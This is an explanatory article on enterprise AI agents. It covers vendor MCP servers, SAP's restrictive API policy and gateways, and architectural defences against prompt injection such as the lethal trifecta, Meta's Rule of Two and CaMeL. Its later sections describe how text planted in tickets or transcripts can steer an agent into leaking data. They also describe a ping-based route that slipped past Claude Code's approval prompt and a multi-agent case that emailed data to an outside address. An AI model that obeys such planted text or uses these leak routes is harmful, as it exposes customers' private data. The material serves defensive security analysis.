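The security review carries over only in part. A review of Claude or Copilot covers how the provider handles company data, but not whether an agent that can write email should also read support tickets, which anyone outside the company can write. Anthropic now lets an administrator authorize a connector once for the whole organization, so that it works when staff first log in, but somebody still has to decide whether to authorize it.

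Yumashev's company initially offered its MCP server both as a hosted service and as a package that ran on customers' computers. It is phasing out the package, partly because security teams resist running outside code on staff machines and partly because customers with old copies kept missing new features.

### Improvements and skills that carry across products

Yumashev argues that a vendor of normal size can't build a better general assistant than the companies that spend billions on models, but it can make the best tool for their assistants to use. Anthropic says a remote server becomes more capable "without you shipping anything new" as more agents adopt the standard and its extensions. A better model might also match Harlow's two names in the help desk and the database, with no change to either product.

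Built-in assistants can benefit from new models too, because most vendors rent their models from the same few providers. A vendor that leaves the assistant to the customer doesn't have to test each new model and adjust prompts for it. But it can no longer hold back a model that handles tickets badly, because its MCP server has to work with whatever agent the customer brings.

Lamanna is enthusiastic, but he doesn't think vendors can simply plug a model into a ten-year-old API. He thinks they have to work on cost, performance and how the agent retrieves data. In his example of search, a person wants ten links but an agent can take a thousand results. That works if the agent filters the results in code. Otherwise, a thousand results of 50 tokens each would take up 50,000 tokens of the context window.

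Skills are a better argument for the single agent. The company would need to set its $100,000 threshold for a large account only in the renewal skill, whereas with separate assistants it would have to enter the threshold in the settings of each one that needed it and update each one when it changed. If the company changed its help desk vendor, it would mainly have to check the step in the skill that searches for tickets. Vendors' assistants could load skills as well, but the company would then have several copies to keep consistent. This advantage still depends on the agent opening the skill, which many models often fail to do.

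### What the vendor saves and what it still pays

A vendor with a built-in assistant buys model use from a provider and resells it. Suppose it charges $20 per user per month and expects to spend $8 on each. A user who costs $30 loses the vendor $10 a month, and the vendor will have more such users as the assistant becomes more useful. Vendors respond with credits and caps, which Yumashev regards as a distraction from the product.

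The margin could rise or fall, though. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. A vendor reselling those models at a fixed price would have made more money, at least until its customers asked for a discount.

When customers use their own assistant, the vendor also has to pay for serving the agents' requests. Lamanna said that request volume at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had grown 14-fold, and expects a similar surge at Microsoft 365 because agents never stop working. A vendor that charges by the seat has to serve that traffic without AI revenue to pay for it, which is one reason vendors have begun to set rules and prices for outside agents.

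Yumashev expects some new customers in return, because people find products through the connector directories inside their assistants. Senechko, who runs engineering at the marketing software company Customer.io, describes this happening there in *What shipping an MCP server taught us about our customers*. After the company built its MCP server in a five-day sprint, developers and solo founders turned up with uses nobody had designed for. Yumashev also calls the directories relatively uncrowded, but that probably won't last, since Claude's grew from over 200 servers in April 2026 to more than 950 by late July.

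### Where a general agent gains little

Yumashev makes an exception for automatic ticket categorization. When a ticket arrives, the help desk can send its text and a list of categories to a model, get back a label such as "billing" or "bug", and save it. This takes one model request per ticket and uses only data the help desk already has.

An outside agent would need something to wake it whenever a ticket came in. It would then load the help desk's tool definitions, call one tool to read the ticket and another to save the label, and take a model turn before each call and one more to finish. For the week's 40 tickets, that comes to 80 tool calls and 120 model turns, against 40 model requests inside the product. The agent's access to contracts and transcripts would add nothing to most of the labels. (An agent could label tickets in batches and save some of this, but then urgent tickets would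 wait for the next batch.)

Something similar may be true of people who spend all day in one product. Jaipuria's *Build the Agent or Power the Agent?* recommends a built-in agent for them and MCP access for everyone else. A support worker who answers tickets all day has the ticket, the customer's earlier messages and the help articles on one screen, and gains little from asking for them in a separate chat window. The sales manager looks at the help desk perhaps once a week. Jaipuria writes for a venture capital firm, and the advice suits investors in either kind of company, but it fits both of these users well.

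### Interactive screens inside the agent

An obvious objection to working through an agent is that text is a poor way to handle a lot of information. If a database query returns 300 rows, a person will want to sort and filter them and open one or two, and in a chat each step takes another message.

The reply is MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server supply a screen along with its data. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced it in January with support from Claude, ChatGPT, the code editor VS Code and Goose, an open agent. Suppose the sales manager's email service used it to review the six drafts:

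1. The service's drafting tool carries a pointer to a screen, which is a bundle of ordinary web code stored on the server.
2. The host fetches the bundle and displays it in the conversation, inside a sandboxed frame with restricted permissions.
3. The host passes the drafts to the screen, which shows each one beside the customer's name.
4. The manager corrects one draft and clicks to approve the rest. The screen asks the host to call the server's tool, and the host can demand the manager's consent first.
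5. The screen reports the choices to the model, which can take them into account in its next turn.

Existing screens let users adjust the settings of an Amplitude chart, build a project timeline in Asana or preview a Slack message before posting it, according to Techzine's *Claude becomes a unified interface for workplace apps*. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) reports that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Postman also supported the extension by April. Support still varies between hosts, so a vendor can't assume that every customer's agent will show its screen. Anthropic finds that servers with screens tend to attract and keep more users. But it gives no figures, and the vendors that build screens may be the ones that put more work into their servers.

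Andrew Harvard, a designer at the payments company Block, sees the extension as part of a change that turns apps into "pluggable components within agents". That seems right for approving six emails, but people also move work from agents into apps. Figma's head of engineering, quoted in the Model Context Protocol release post of July 2026, says people use its MCP server to bring what an agent has made onto Figma's canvas and refine it with their team. Lamanna likewise expects people to keep opening individual apps when they need them.

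### Dependence on the model provider

A company that replaces ten assistants with one has fewer suppliers to manage but would lose more if that one failed. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that Anthropic received an order in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, says the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everybody. In a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, another automation company, 47% of enterprises said they would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. Executives may overstate that risk, and Zapier benefits from the worry because it sells software that connects to many AI vendors.

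Built-in assistants depend on model providers too, and the same order would have stopped any that ran on Anthropic's top models. But ten vendors are unlikely to have all chosen the same model, so some of the assistants would have kept working. In either case, the sales manager could still log in to the help desk and the database and do the job by hand.

Supporters can answer that the connections and skills use open formats, so a company can point another supplier's agent at the same servers. The gap between suppliers is also small. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and no provider can switch off a model that a company runs on its own machines. Karstens says teams that had planned for a model to disappear barely noticed the summer shutdown.

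The agent's knowledge of the company is harder to move to another agent. Microsoft's Work IQ, for example, analyses email, chats, meetings and people's habits so that Copilot can make better suggestions. Yumashev counts such accumulated context among the main strengths of the customer's own assistant, but it would also make the assistant hard to leave. Storing a renewal skill in a plain text file lets another agent read at least part of that knowledge.

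### Losing the assistant and losing the software

People often merge the prediction that built-in assistants will lose their purpose with the prediction that the software underneath them will too. Yumashev, who still sells help desk software, makes only the first prediction, and only about the assistant people talk to.

Bishop (2026), in *'Agents are very harsh customers'*, reports Lamanna's view that most business software will end up running behind agents, with less pricing power and less loyal customers. Agents would still depend on that software. The sales manager's agent needs the help desk to hold the tickets and the database to hold the contract values, and it needs both to refuse requests that the manager has no right to make. Without a help desk, somebody would have to build one to receive and store customers' messages, record who was handling each one and keep the history for years.

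Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, also expects agents to use business software rather than replace it, according to The Indian Express' *What is Headless 360, Salesforce’s new suite of tools*. Salesforce is betting on the same outcome with Headless 360, which opens its platform to Copilot, Gemini and Claude through more than 60 new MCP tools.

The current disagreement is over what vendors can charge. Maruccia, in *Will AI agents need to buy their own software licenses?*, reports that Microsoft's Rajesh Jha hopes agents will need their own licences, so that ten employees with five agents each would mean 50 more licences. Nenad Milicevic of the consultancy AlixPartners expects companies to have fewer people using the software, and thinks vendors that charge heavily for agents could lose customers to rivals with easier terms.

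I find Lamanna's point about loyalty more convincing for some products than others. An agent can easily drop a supplier that it chooses afresh for each job, such as a web search service. The sales manager's agent can't change help desks from one day to the next, because the ticket history is in the current one. But the company could switch more easily than before, because staff who only ever asked Claude about tickets wouldn't have to learn the new product's screens. That gives the current vendor less bargaining power at the next renewal.

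Built-in agents may also survive by becoming available inside other companies' platforms. In November 2026, Adobe made its agent for customer experience work available inside platforms from Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Integrates Agentic CX Enterprise Coworker Into AI Platforms* (2026). A marketing team can now use Adobe's agent within the general assistant its company already pays for.

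## The case for AI access run by the software vendor

One agent can work across a company's software only if the vendors allow it, and some vendors now set conditions. SAP, a German company whose software large businesses use for accounting, purchasing, payroll and inventory, has some of the strictest. On 27 April 2026 it barred outside agents from its APIs except through routes it endorses. SAP sells its own AI, called Joule, so it has a commercial interest in the restriction, but some of its technical arguments would still hold for a vendor that sold no AI.

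### What SAP's policy forbids

SAP's API policy (2026) lets customers use published APIs for their documented purposes. Section 2.2.2 forbids connecting those APIs to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", unless the connection uses an architecture or service that SAP has endorsed for the purpose. The sales manager's agent fits this description because it chooses each call after reading earlier results, but a program that copies new orders to a warehouse the same way every night does not.

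The same section forbids large-scale copying of data outside endorsed routes. SAP may monitor use and slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Customers may not get around the controls with proxies, gateways or their own code. The policy does not affect data exports that the law requires.

SAP endorses three main routes for AI access. Suppose the sales manager's company keeps its customer accounts in SAP, and the agent has to identify which of the 25 companies with tickets are large accounts.

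| Route | What the manager's agent does | What SAP supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent link | Asks a Joule agent which of the 25 are large accounts | An agent that interprets the question, looks up the records and answers |
| MCP Gateway | Calls a tool built from SAP's APIs and works through the records itself | A checkpoint that verifies credentials and limits traffic |
| Business Data Cloud | Analyses a large body of account data | A service for sharing data in bulk |

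Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent hand a task to another. SAP prefers this route because its own agents already have the business context. The outside agent never calls the APIs.

### Load on a shared system

Anirban Majumdar, who heads the office of the chief technology officer at SAP, defended the policy in a paid article for VentureBeat. SAP built its APIs for jobs such as fetching a sales order or starting a payment run. A person decided in advance which calls a program would make and roughly how often, whereas an agent decides as it goes and may make thousands of calls in a row to work out how the data fits together.

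*SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the Americas' SAP user group ASUG, covers a webinar that SAP held for customers on 30 June. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, said that agents with little context often work by trial and error, which multiplies their API calls. The load on some products had grown so sharply that SAP slowed down certain customers to keep them from degrading the service for others.

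This can happen because many customers of a cloud product share the same machines. Suppose 50 customers share a system that can handle 100 requests a second, and each normally sends one. If 500 employees of one customer each start an agent at the same time, and each agent makes 30 calls in the first minute, that customer sends 250 requests a second and all 50 customers have to wait.

SAP told the webinar that AI traffic was growing several times faster than human activity, but gave no figure for AI's share. The claim is believable because Microsoft's Lamanna reported 14-fold growth in requests at GitHub.

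But the harm comes from the number of requests, whoever's agent sends them. In the example, a cap of two requests a second per customer would protect the other 49. SAP already had such limits in several products, including its personnel and purchasing software, and Techzine (2026) argues that it could simply have tightened them. SAP's best answer is that a cap also stops useful work. An agent that wastes calls would reach the cap by mid-morning, whereas one with knowledge of the data would finish within it. That is a stronger reason to give outside agents better tools than to keep them off the APIs.

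The argument about neighbours also doesn't apply to customers who run SAP on their own servers, where a runaway agent slows down only its owner. Section 2.2.2 makes no exception for these customers, although they are a large group. Inside IT's *SAP-Fachkräfte nicht bereit für die KI-Zukunft* reports a survey in which 48% of members of DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, ran SAP mostly on their own premises and 11% mostly in the cloud.

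### What the vendor knows about its data

A record that is easy to fetch can still be hard to interpret. Majumdar gives the example of a sales order's net value, which means little without the currency. An account worth 90,000 a year is above the manager's $100,000 threshold if the figure is in pounds, but not if it is in dollars. A sales order also leads to a delivery, a bill and an entry in the accounts, and the vendor knows the required sequence. When a field's meaning changes, the vendor knows because it made the change, and it can update its own agent the same day.

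An agent's mistakes do more harm when it changes data than when it only reads it. If it misreads a value, an email may go to the wrong customer, but a wrong posting in the accounts may trigger a payment. SAP warns that connecting an MCP server directly to its raw APIs carries a significant risk of incorrect transactions.

Majumdar also reports that a question about an employee's manager and peers used 565,000 tokens ($1.70) through a standard MCP connection, which lacked context about the data, and 80,000 ($0.24) through one that had it. SAP chose this single query, so it is weak evidence about the average job. The example also compares two kinds of connection, not an outside agent with Joule. The saving comes from describing the data well and returning less of it. A vendor could do both in tools that any agent can use. SAP makes much the same claim for its MCP Gateway, where a purpose-built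 tool replaces a long raw response.

ServiceNow, whose software runs IT support and other internal processes, takes this approach. According to Techzine, its Action Fabric opens twenty years of workflows, approval chains and business rules to any agent, through MCP or ordinary APIs. The outside agent decides to start a workflow, and ServiceNow's software carries out the steps in a fixed order without another model. Because the vendor's knowledge is built into the workflow, customers get the benefit of it with any agent they choose.

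Techzine contrasts this with the A2A route, where the outside model reasons about the job, then Joule's model reasons about the request. It concludes that customers pay twice, wait twice and lose certainty about which steps will run. In its example, a bank disputing a fraudulent card charge wants the same actions in the same order every time. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, replied that rule-based processes don't need an agent and can use the public APIs. But if the cardholder reports the fraud to an outside agent, section 2.2.2 bars that agent from calling those APIs.

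"Twice" probably overstates the cost. When Joule looks up the 25 companies, the outside agent reads only a short answer instead of loading the raw records into its context window. The total cost could rise or fall depending on the job, and Techzine gives no measurements. The objection about certainty is stronger, because the second model could also misread the request, and the user can't easily check how it interpreted it.

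### Roles, records and security

Every call to SAP's data goes through SAP's systems, whether it comes from Claude, Copilot or an older program. As the vendor, SAP can therefore apply one set of access roles to all callers and keep one record of what they did. The alternative is to piece that record together from the logs of each agent's supplier.

Under SAP's guidance for MCP servers, a server should exchange the user's access token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. If the server passed the original token through, the agent would have all the user's permissions and the log would show only the user. The server should also log each call's caller, parameters, target and result. In the MCP Gateway, every agent registers and gets its own credentials, and an analytics view shows which agents use which tools.

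This part of the case is sound regardless of SAP's motives, because only the service that holds the data can refuse every improper request for it. It requires a checkpoint, but it doesn't require agents to use the vendor's model. An outside agent that goes through the MCP Gateway is subject to the same role permissions as Joule, and its actions are recorded in the same way.

Majumdar's security argument concerns MCP servers, the software that connects agents to outside services. Many come from volunteers or small suppliers, and research Majumdar cites found that most of the servers examined had long-lived credentials or identifiable security flaws. Such a server is dangerous when it holds a login to a company's accounts. However, in the week SAP published the policy, a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud got into software packages from SAP's own ecosystem, so customers also have to check what they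 install from large vendors.

### How SAP relaxed its rules

SAP has eased the policy mainly through guidance. In May, Saueressig told Techzine that agents could connect only by using A2A through Joule. By the webinar on 30 June, SAP had also begun to allow MCP servers run by customers or other suppliers, at the customer's own risk. In its slides, SAP promised that customers could use any AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture, that it would talk to a customer before restricting anything, and that there would be no automatic blocks.

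At that time, the only interface SAP had prohibited by name was ODP-RFC, an internal one that some customers used to copy data out in bulk. A 9 June security patch blocks this use. Affected customers can suspend the patch until 31 December 2026, and a documented alternative is still available.

SAP's guidance lets customers connect agents through outside MCP servers if they follow the whole API policy, and it singles out the general controls. Those controls include section 2.2.2, which bans agents outside endorsed routes, so read literally, the policy could forbid the connection that the guidance permits. SAP lists the arrangement among its reference architectures, which suggests that it counts as endorsed, but a careful customer would ask SAP to confirm this in writing. SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter*, the documentation for a tool that turns customers' own applications into MCP servers,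 states that the tool is not an endorsed route to SAP's application APIs.

At the webinar, a participant pointed out that the policy is worded much more strictly than SAP's published answers to common questions. SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the answers explain how to work within it. That is enough until the two sides disagree, when a customer would rather have the permission in the contract. SAPinsider (2026) describes contract renewal as the moment of enforcement and reports a warning from VASPP, a consultancy that sells SAP services, that customers approaching renewal are overdue to review their integrations.

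The A2A route arrived later than the rule that depends on it. In July its gateway was still unfinished. In late October SAP announced that other suppliers' agents could call Joule agents through a governed gateway, and ITWeb's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* quotes chief technology officer Philipp Herzig as promising "full interoperability". Another product, the Enterprise AI Gateway, will manage a company's AI traffic in one place and is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to Mynavi News' *SAPジャパン、基幹業務向けAIエージェントの提供を開始* (2026).

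### Replies from user groups and analysts

DSAG responded two days after SAP published the policy. In *New SAP API Policy* (2026), it accepts that the security concerns are legitimate but finds that the restrictions appear "to go beyond what is technically necessary". Much of its complaint is about contracts. The policy depends on a list of published APIs and on product documentation, and DSAG doubts that either is clearly part of the contract. If SAP can edit them on its own, it can change what customers are allowed to do after they have built something. DSAG also asked for longer transition periods and no added costs.

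Some customers will have little choice but to rebuild their integrations. Robert Holland, who leads research at SAPinsider, says in ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* that companies often use undocumented interfaces because the published ones don't return the same data. Holland thinks SAP is acting too late.

ASUG gives a milder account, in which customers can keep using published APIs and their own code as before, and SAP wants to contact them before it enforces anything on existing integrations.

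The harshest reading comes from Forrester, a research firm that advises software buyers. Its *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) argues that a closed system works for a vendor with the best product, but that SAP is closing its system "from a position of AI weakness". As evidence, it notes that SAP made its agent-building tool, Joule Studio, free until the end of 2026, while Microsoft's Copilot passed 20 million paid seats. The free offer is only weak evidence, since strong vendors often make such offers too.

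Usage data would be better evidence, but the figures are disputed. A DSAG survey found that 3% of SAP customers used Joule in production, while 77% of those already active in AI used Copilot. Saueressig objected that fewer than 100 organizations had taken part, and said that 68% of SAP's Fortune 500 customers use SAP's AI. The 68% figure isn't specific to Joule, and SAP has sold AI features for ten years.

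Forrester's more useful point is that a company could build its agents around SAP's approved route before knowing what it will cost. In May SAP had not published 2027 prices for A2A traffic, Joule Studio or heavy use of the gateway, and the free period ends this month. Customers have reason to worry, because in 2017 a British judge ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed SAP more than £54 million after people using Salesforce reached SAP data indirectly without the right licences.

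SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has said that the company won't charge customers for access to their own data. Constellation Research's *How much oxygen will SAP's new API suck up at Sapphire?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SAP will protect "the IP, the domain know-how sitting in our ERP" (ERP is the general name for software like SAP's). Majumdar makes the same distinction, arguing that an agent that reads enough orders, deliveries and bills picks up the model of a business that SAP spent five decades building.

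This claim is about competition and doesn't depend on stability or security. It applies somewhat to a rival that copies records in bulk to learn how they relate, but much less to the sales manager's agent, which looks up 25 companies for one job. The model behind that agent doesn't learn from what it reads unless somebody saves the text or trains on it. Techzine responds to the whole argument by saying that customers would choose Joule freely if its knowledge were as valuable as SAP believes.

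### Slack, Salesforce and Amazon

In June 2025 Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, changed its terms to bar outside AI applications from indexing, copying or storing messages long-term. March (2025), in *Salesforce Is Not the Only Tech Provider Blocking AI Tools*, quotes Salesforce as saying it was "reinforcing safeguards" on the storage and use of data. Critics objected that customers could no longer use their own messages with the AI of their choice. One consultant estimated that exporting a year's messages could take months.

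The rule matters most to search products, which build an index in advance. An agent that needs one thread for one job doesn't require a permanent copy. A question such as "what have we ever promised this customer?" is harder to answer, because without an index the agent has to search the live service each time and can use only what that search returns.

Salesforce has since opened its main platform to outside agents through Headless 360. The two decisions can be consistent, because a vendor may welcome agents that act inside its product, which keep the product necessary, while resisting copies of its data, which would make the product easier to replace. Limiting copies can also protect privacy, since a message that someone deletes in Slack may survive in another company's index.

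Amazon went further than any of these business vendors. Bishop reports that by the end of September 2026, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse agent from shopping on its site. Muse works for a consumer, who has no contract with Amazon about API access and no IT department to negotiate one. A business that dislikes SAP's terms can raise them at renewal, but a shopper can only use Amazon's own site and app or shop elsewhere. Few of SAP's technical arguments apply to Amazon either, because a shop's pages are meant for the public and ordering a pair of shoes requires no knowledge of anybody's accounts.

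### What a vendor's gateway cannot see

A gateway at the edge of SAP's system receives the caller's identity, the requested tool and its arguments. It does not receive the manager's original request, the 40 support tickets or the renewal transcripts, because MCP sends a server only the contents of the call. The A2A route also omits these unless the outside agent includes them in the task it hands over.

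This limits what the vendor can judge. Suppose the agent matches Harlow's ticket to the wrong company in SAP. The gateway receives a request for that company's record from an agent with a valid token, acting for a manager who is allowed to read it, so every check passes. The email service's checks also pass, because the draft is well formed and addressed to a real customer contact. Neither vendor has a record of the mistake, because it happened between the two services, in the agent's context window.

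The same gap exists if the ticket contained planted instructions to collect contact details, because SAP's log would show an ordinary lookup. Once the records have left SAP, its gateway also can't detect whether the agent summarized them for the manager or pasted them into a message to someone else. The vendor can limit the damage by allowing only small reads or requiring approval for changes, but these rules are the same whether or not the agent has gone wrong.

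SAP's MCP Gateway can also carry calls to other vendors' APIs, so a company could route all four of the sales manager's services through it and get one log of all 26 calls. That log would link the ticket search to the Harlow lookup and the draft, which would help an investigator. But one software vendor would then handle the traffic to its competitors' products, under rules it wrote, so some companies will prefer to run their own gateway.

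## The case for hard limits outside the model

A vendor's gateway can't detect instructions planted in a support ticket. The model reads the ticket, but many security researchers think no model can reliably catch such instructions. They want the software around the model to determine what the agent can do, regardless of the model's output.

### Why a model makes a poor guard

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if the user had written it. In the sales manager's job, the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the 40 tickets all enter the context window as a single sequence of tokens. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow written instructions, and that they will follow instructions no matter who wrote them.

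Older software had a similar problem and mostly solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the website's database runs it. Programmers now send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix doesn't work for language models because they have no separate input for data and only predict the next token from all the text so far. Marking which text is data, or training a model to rank its user's instructions above others, makes prompt injection harder. But David C thinks it may never be completely preventable, and advises relying on safeguards that contain no language model.

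One rule in the same article is that a model reading a party's text should keep only that party's privileges. After reading Harlow's ticket, the sales manager's agent could do only what Harlow could, such as look at Harlow's own tickets. It couldn't open the customer database, so the job would stop at the second step.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less drastic approach, in which agent software treats the model the way an operating system treats programs. An operating system assumes that any program might misbehave, so it checks the program's requests for files or the network. Similarly, a piece of ordinary code called a reference monitor would compare every action the model requests with a written policy before anything happens. The check doesn't depend on the reason for the request, so it applies equally to requests caused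 by hostile text, an honest mistake or the model's own bad aims.

In one analysis of eleven attacks on real products, all eleven involved a failure to control where information could flow. For example, Claude Code asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly exempted ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Ping looks up that computer's name online, and an attacker could use the lookup to send secrets off the machine.

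### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The sales manager's four connectors meet these conditions as follows, if each has only the access the job needs.

| Connector | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
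| Help desk, search only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer database, read only | Yes | No | No |
| Meeting transcripts, read only | Yes | Yes, because customers speak on the calls | No |
| Email, write and send only | No | No | Yes |

A security team that reviewed these one at a time could reasonably approve all four, but the help desk and email together are enough for a theft. The week's tickets come from 25 companies, and each company's messages are private from the others. Text planted in one ticket could lead the agent to email the contents of another. With access to the database, the agent could also leak contract values.

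A connector's risk therefore depends on what else the customer has connected. The team could correctly approve the help desk connector in March, then make it dangerous in June by adding email. Willison reports that vendors usually fixed such holes in their own products quickly, mostly by blocking the route by which data could leave. With an outside agent, though, the customer chooses the combination, and no vendor can fix it.

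Real connectors often don't fit the table neatly. GitHub's MCP server could read public bug reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish changes, so it met all three conditions alone. So does an email connector that can read the mailbox as well as send messages. Some ways for data to leave are also easy to overlook. Loading an image or offering the user a link to click can pass data to whoever runs the server at that address, so removing the "send" tool isn't enough if the chat window loads images from any address.

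### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, it requires human supervision or some other reliable check.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as sending messages. An agent that reads tickets and updates the customer database cannot send data out, but it could still overwrite records on an attacker's behalf. Meta's rule would require supervision for this agent.

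The sales manager's company could try to remove any of the three. It could block outsiders' text from the help desk by having the search return only account numbers and dates, since the job needs nothing more from the tickets. Outsiders' text is harder to remove from the transcripts, because the agent has to read the customers' own words to find the promises. If the company removed private data, the agent would have nothing to write about.

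The emails still need a safeguard. The email tool could accept only addresses from the customer database, which would stop a message to a stranger but not one that gives Harlow's contract terms to another customer, who is in the database too. The other option is for the manager to check all six drafts, which depends on how carefully the manager reads them.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some popular uses well, such as background work with nobody there to approve anything. The sales manager's remote agent works this way whenever it runs with the laptop shut. The rule also doesn't cover the agent's mistakes, such as the wrong match between Harlow's two names.

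### A planner that never reads the data

Splitting the model's work relaxes these restrictions somewhat. Willison sketched the idea in 2023: one model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, turned the sketch into a working system. Its planner writes the whole job as a program in a restricted form of Python before any data arrives. For the sales manager, the program might be:

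```python
tickets = search_tickets(opened_after="2026-11-30")
accounts = look_up_companies({t.company for t in tickets})
for a in accounts:
    if a.contract_value >= 100_000:
        call = read_latest_renewal_call(a.id)
        promises = ask_quarantined_model(
            "List what we promised this customer.", call)
        create_draft(to=a.contact, body=promises)
```

Suppose that one ticket and Harlow's transcript both contain planted instructions.

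1. The planner receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. The descriptions have to specify what each tool returns, because the planner can't look at a result to find out.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the search and stores the 40 tickets in a variable. The program uses only their company names, so neither model reads the planted text.
3. The interpreter looks up the companies and selects the six large accounts.
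4. The quarantined model reads Harlow's transcript. The planted text may make it return a false promise, but it has no tools to do anything else with, and its answer goes into a variable that the planner never sees.
5. Before creating the draft, the interpreter checks tags that it has attached to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Harlow took part in the call, so Harlow's contact may read text drawn from it, and the draft goes ahead.

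If a bug in the program had put another customer's promises into Harlow's draft, step 5 would have blocked it. The company has to write the rule for this step itself. In CaMeL, a policy is a short function that takes a tool call with its tags and allows or denies it.

This trace follows only the text of the email. A stricter policy would also trace how the agent found the recipient. The lookup started from company names in tickets written by outsiders, so a rule that no untrusted data may influence the choice of recipient would block all six drafts.

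### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that every tool call the agent makes must belong to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Data can decide which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. The sales manager's program has no line that sends a message to a stranger or deletes a record, so no ticket can make the agent do either, however it is worded.

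Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, work out a mathematical version of this guarantee, in which changing a value labeled untrusted cannot change any value that tests as trusted. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter does not always meet it, because it can label a variable as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined its value. This can happen when the condition makes the program skip a branch that would have changed the variable.

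The guarantee does not ensure that what the drafts say is true. A customer could also file a ticket under Harlow's name, causing the agent to draft an email to Harlow, which the plan allows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It matters more for agents that click through websites. In the paper's example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices.

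The planner must also rely on some inputs being trustworthy. Tool descriptions are treated as trusted, and a company's skills presumably would be too, so a malicious skill could corrupt the plan from the start.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL covers a single agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent coordinated two others, one that queried a database and one that sent notifications. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

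The coordinating agent had correctly handled the summary as untrusted data, but it then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's instructions. The paper includes a proof that, under mild assumptions, any system of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed fix, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can use through variables but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. SAP's preferred arrangement, in which an outside agent sends a Joule agent a question in ordinary language, could have the same weakness unless the receiving side also separates pasted data from the request.

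### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how much work agents still finish under these limits. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped create CaMeL, so the test isn't fully independent. They used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others, and dropped 29 tasks that couldn't be done as written. These are the success rates on the remaining 112.

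| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 completed 6 fewer of the 112 tasks and Fable 5 completed 24 fewer. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points, so GPT-5.5's drop could be due to chance, but Fable 5's is too large for that. The drop tends to shrink as models improve, though not steadily.

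Most failures happened because agents committed to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches it already has. The sales manager's planner would never see Harlow's two names, so it would have to anticipate mismatches and write a step for them. Some agents also received data for the wrong machine or period and carried on, because their plans included no check for this.

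These tests ran CaMeL with no policies on data, so they don't show how many legitimate tasks its refusals would block. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with policies but without attacks on AgentDojo's 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and its policies stopped at least 17 others even though every request was legitimate. A better planner would probably have found permitted ways to do some of the blocked tasks.

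Agents that operate a screen lose more performance. Foerster and colleagues found that their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The planner can't look at the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

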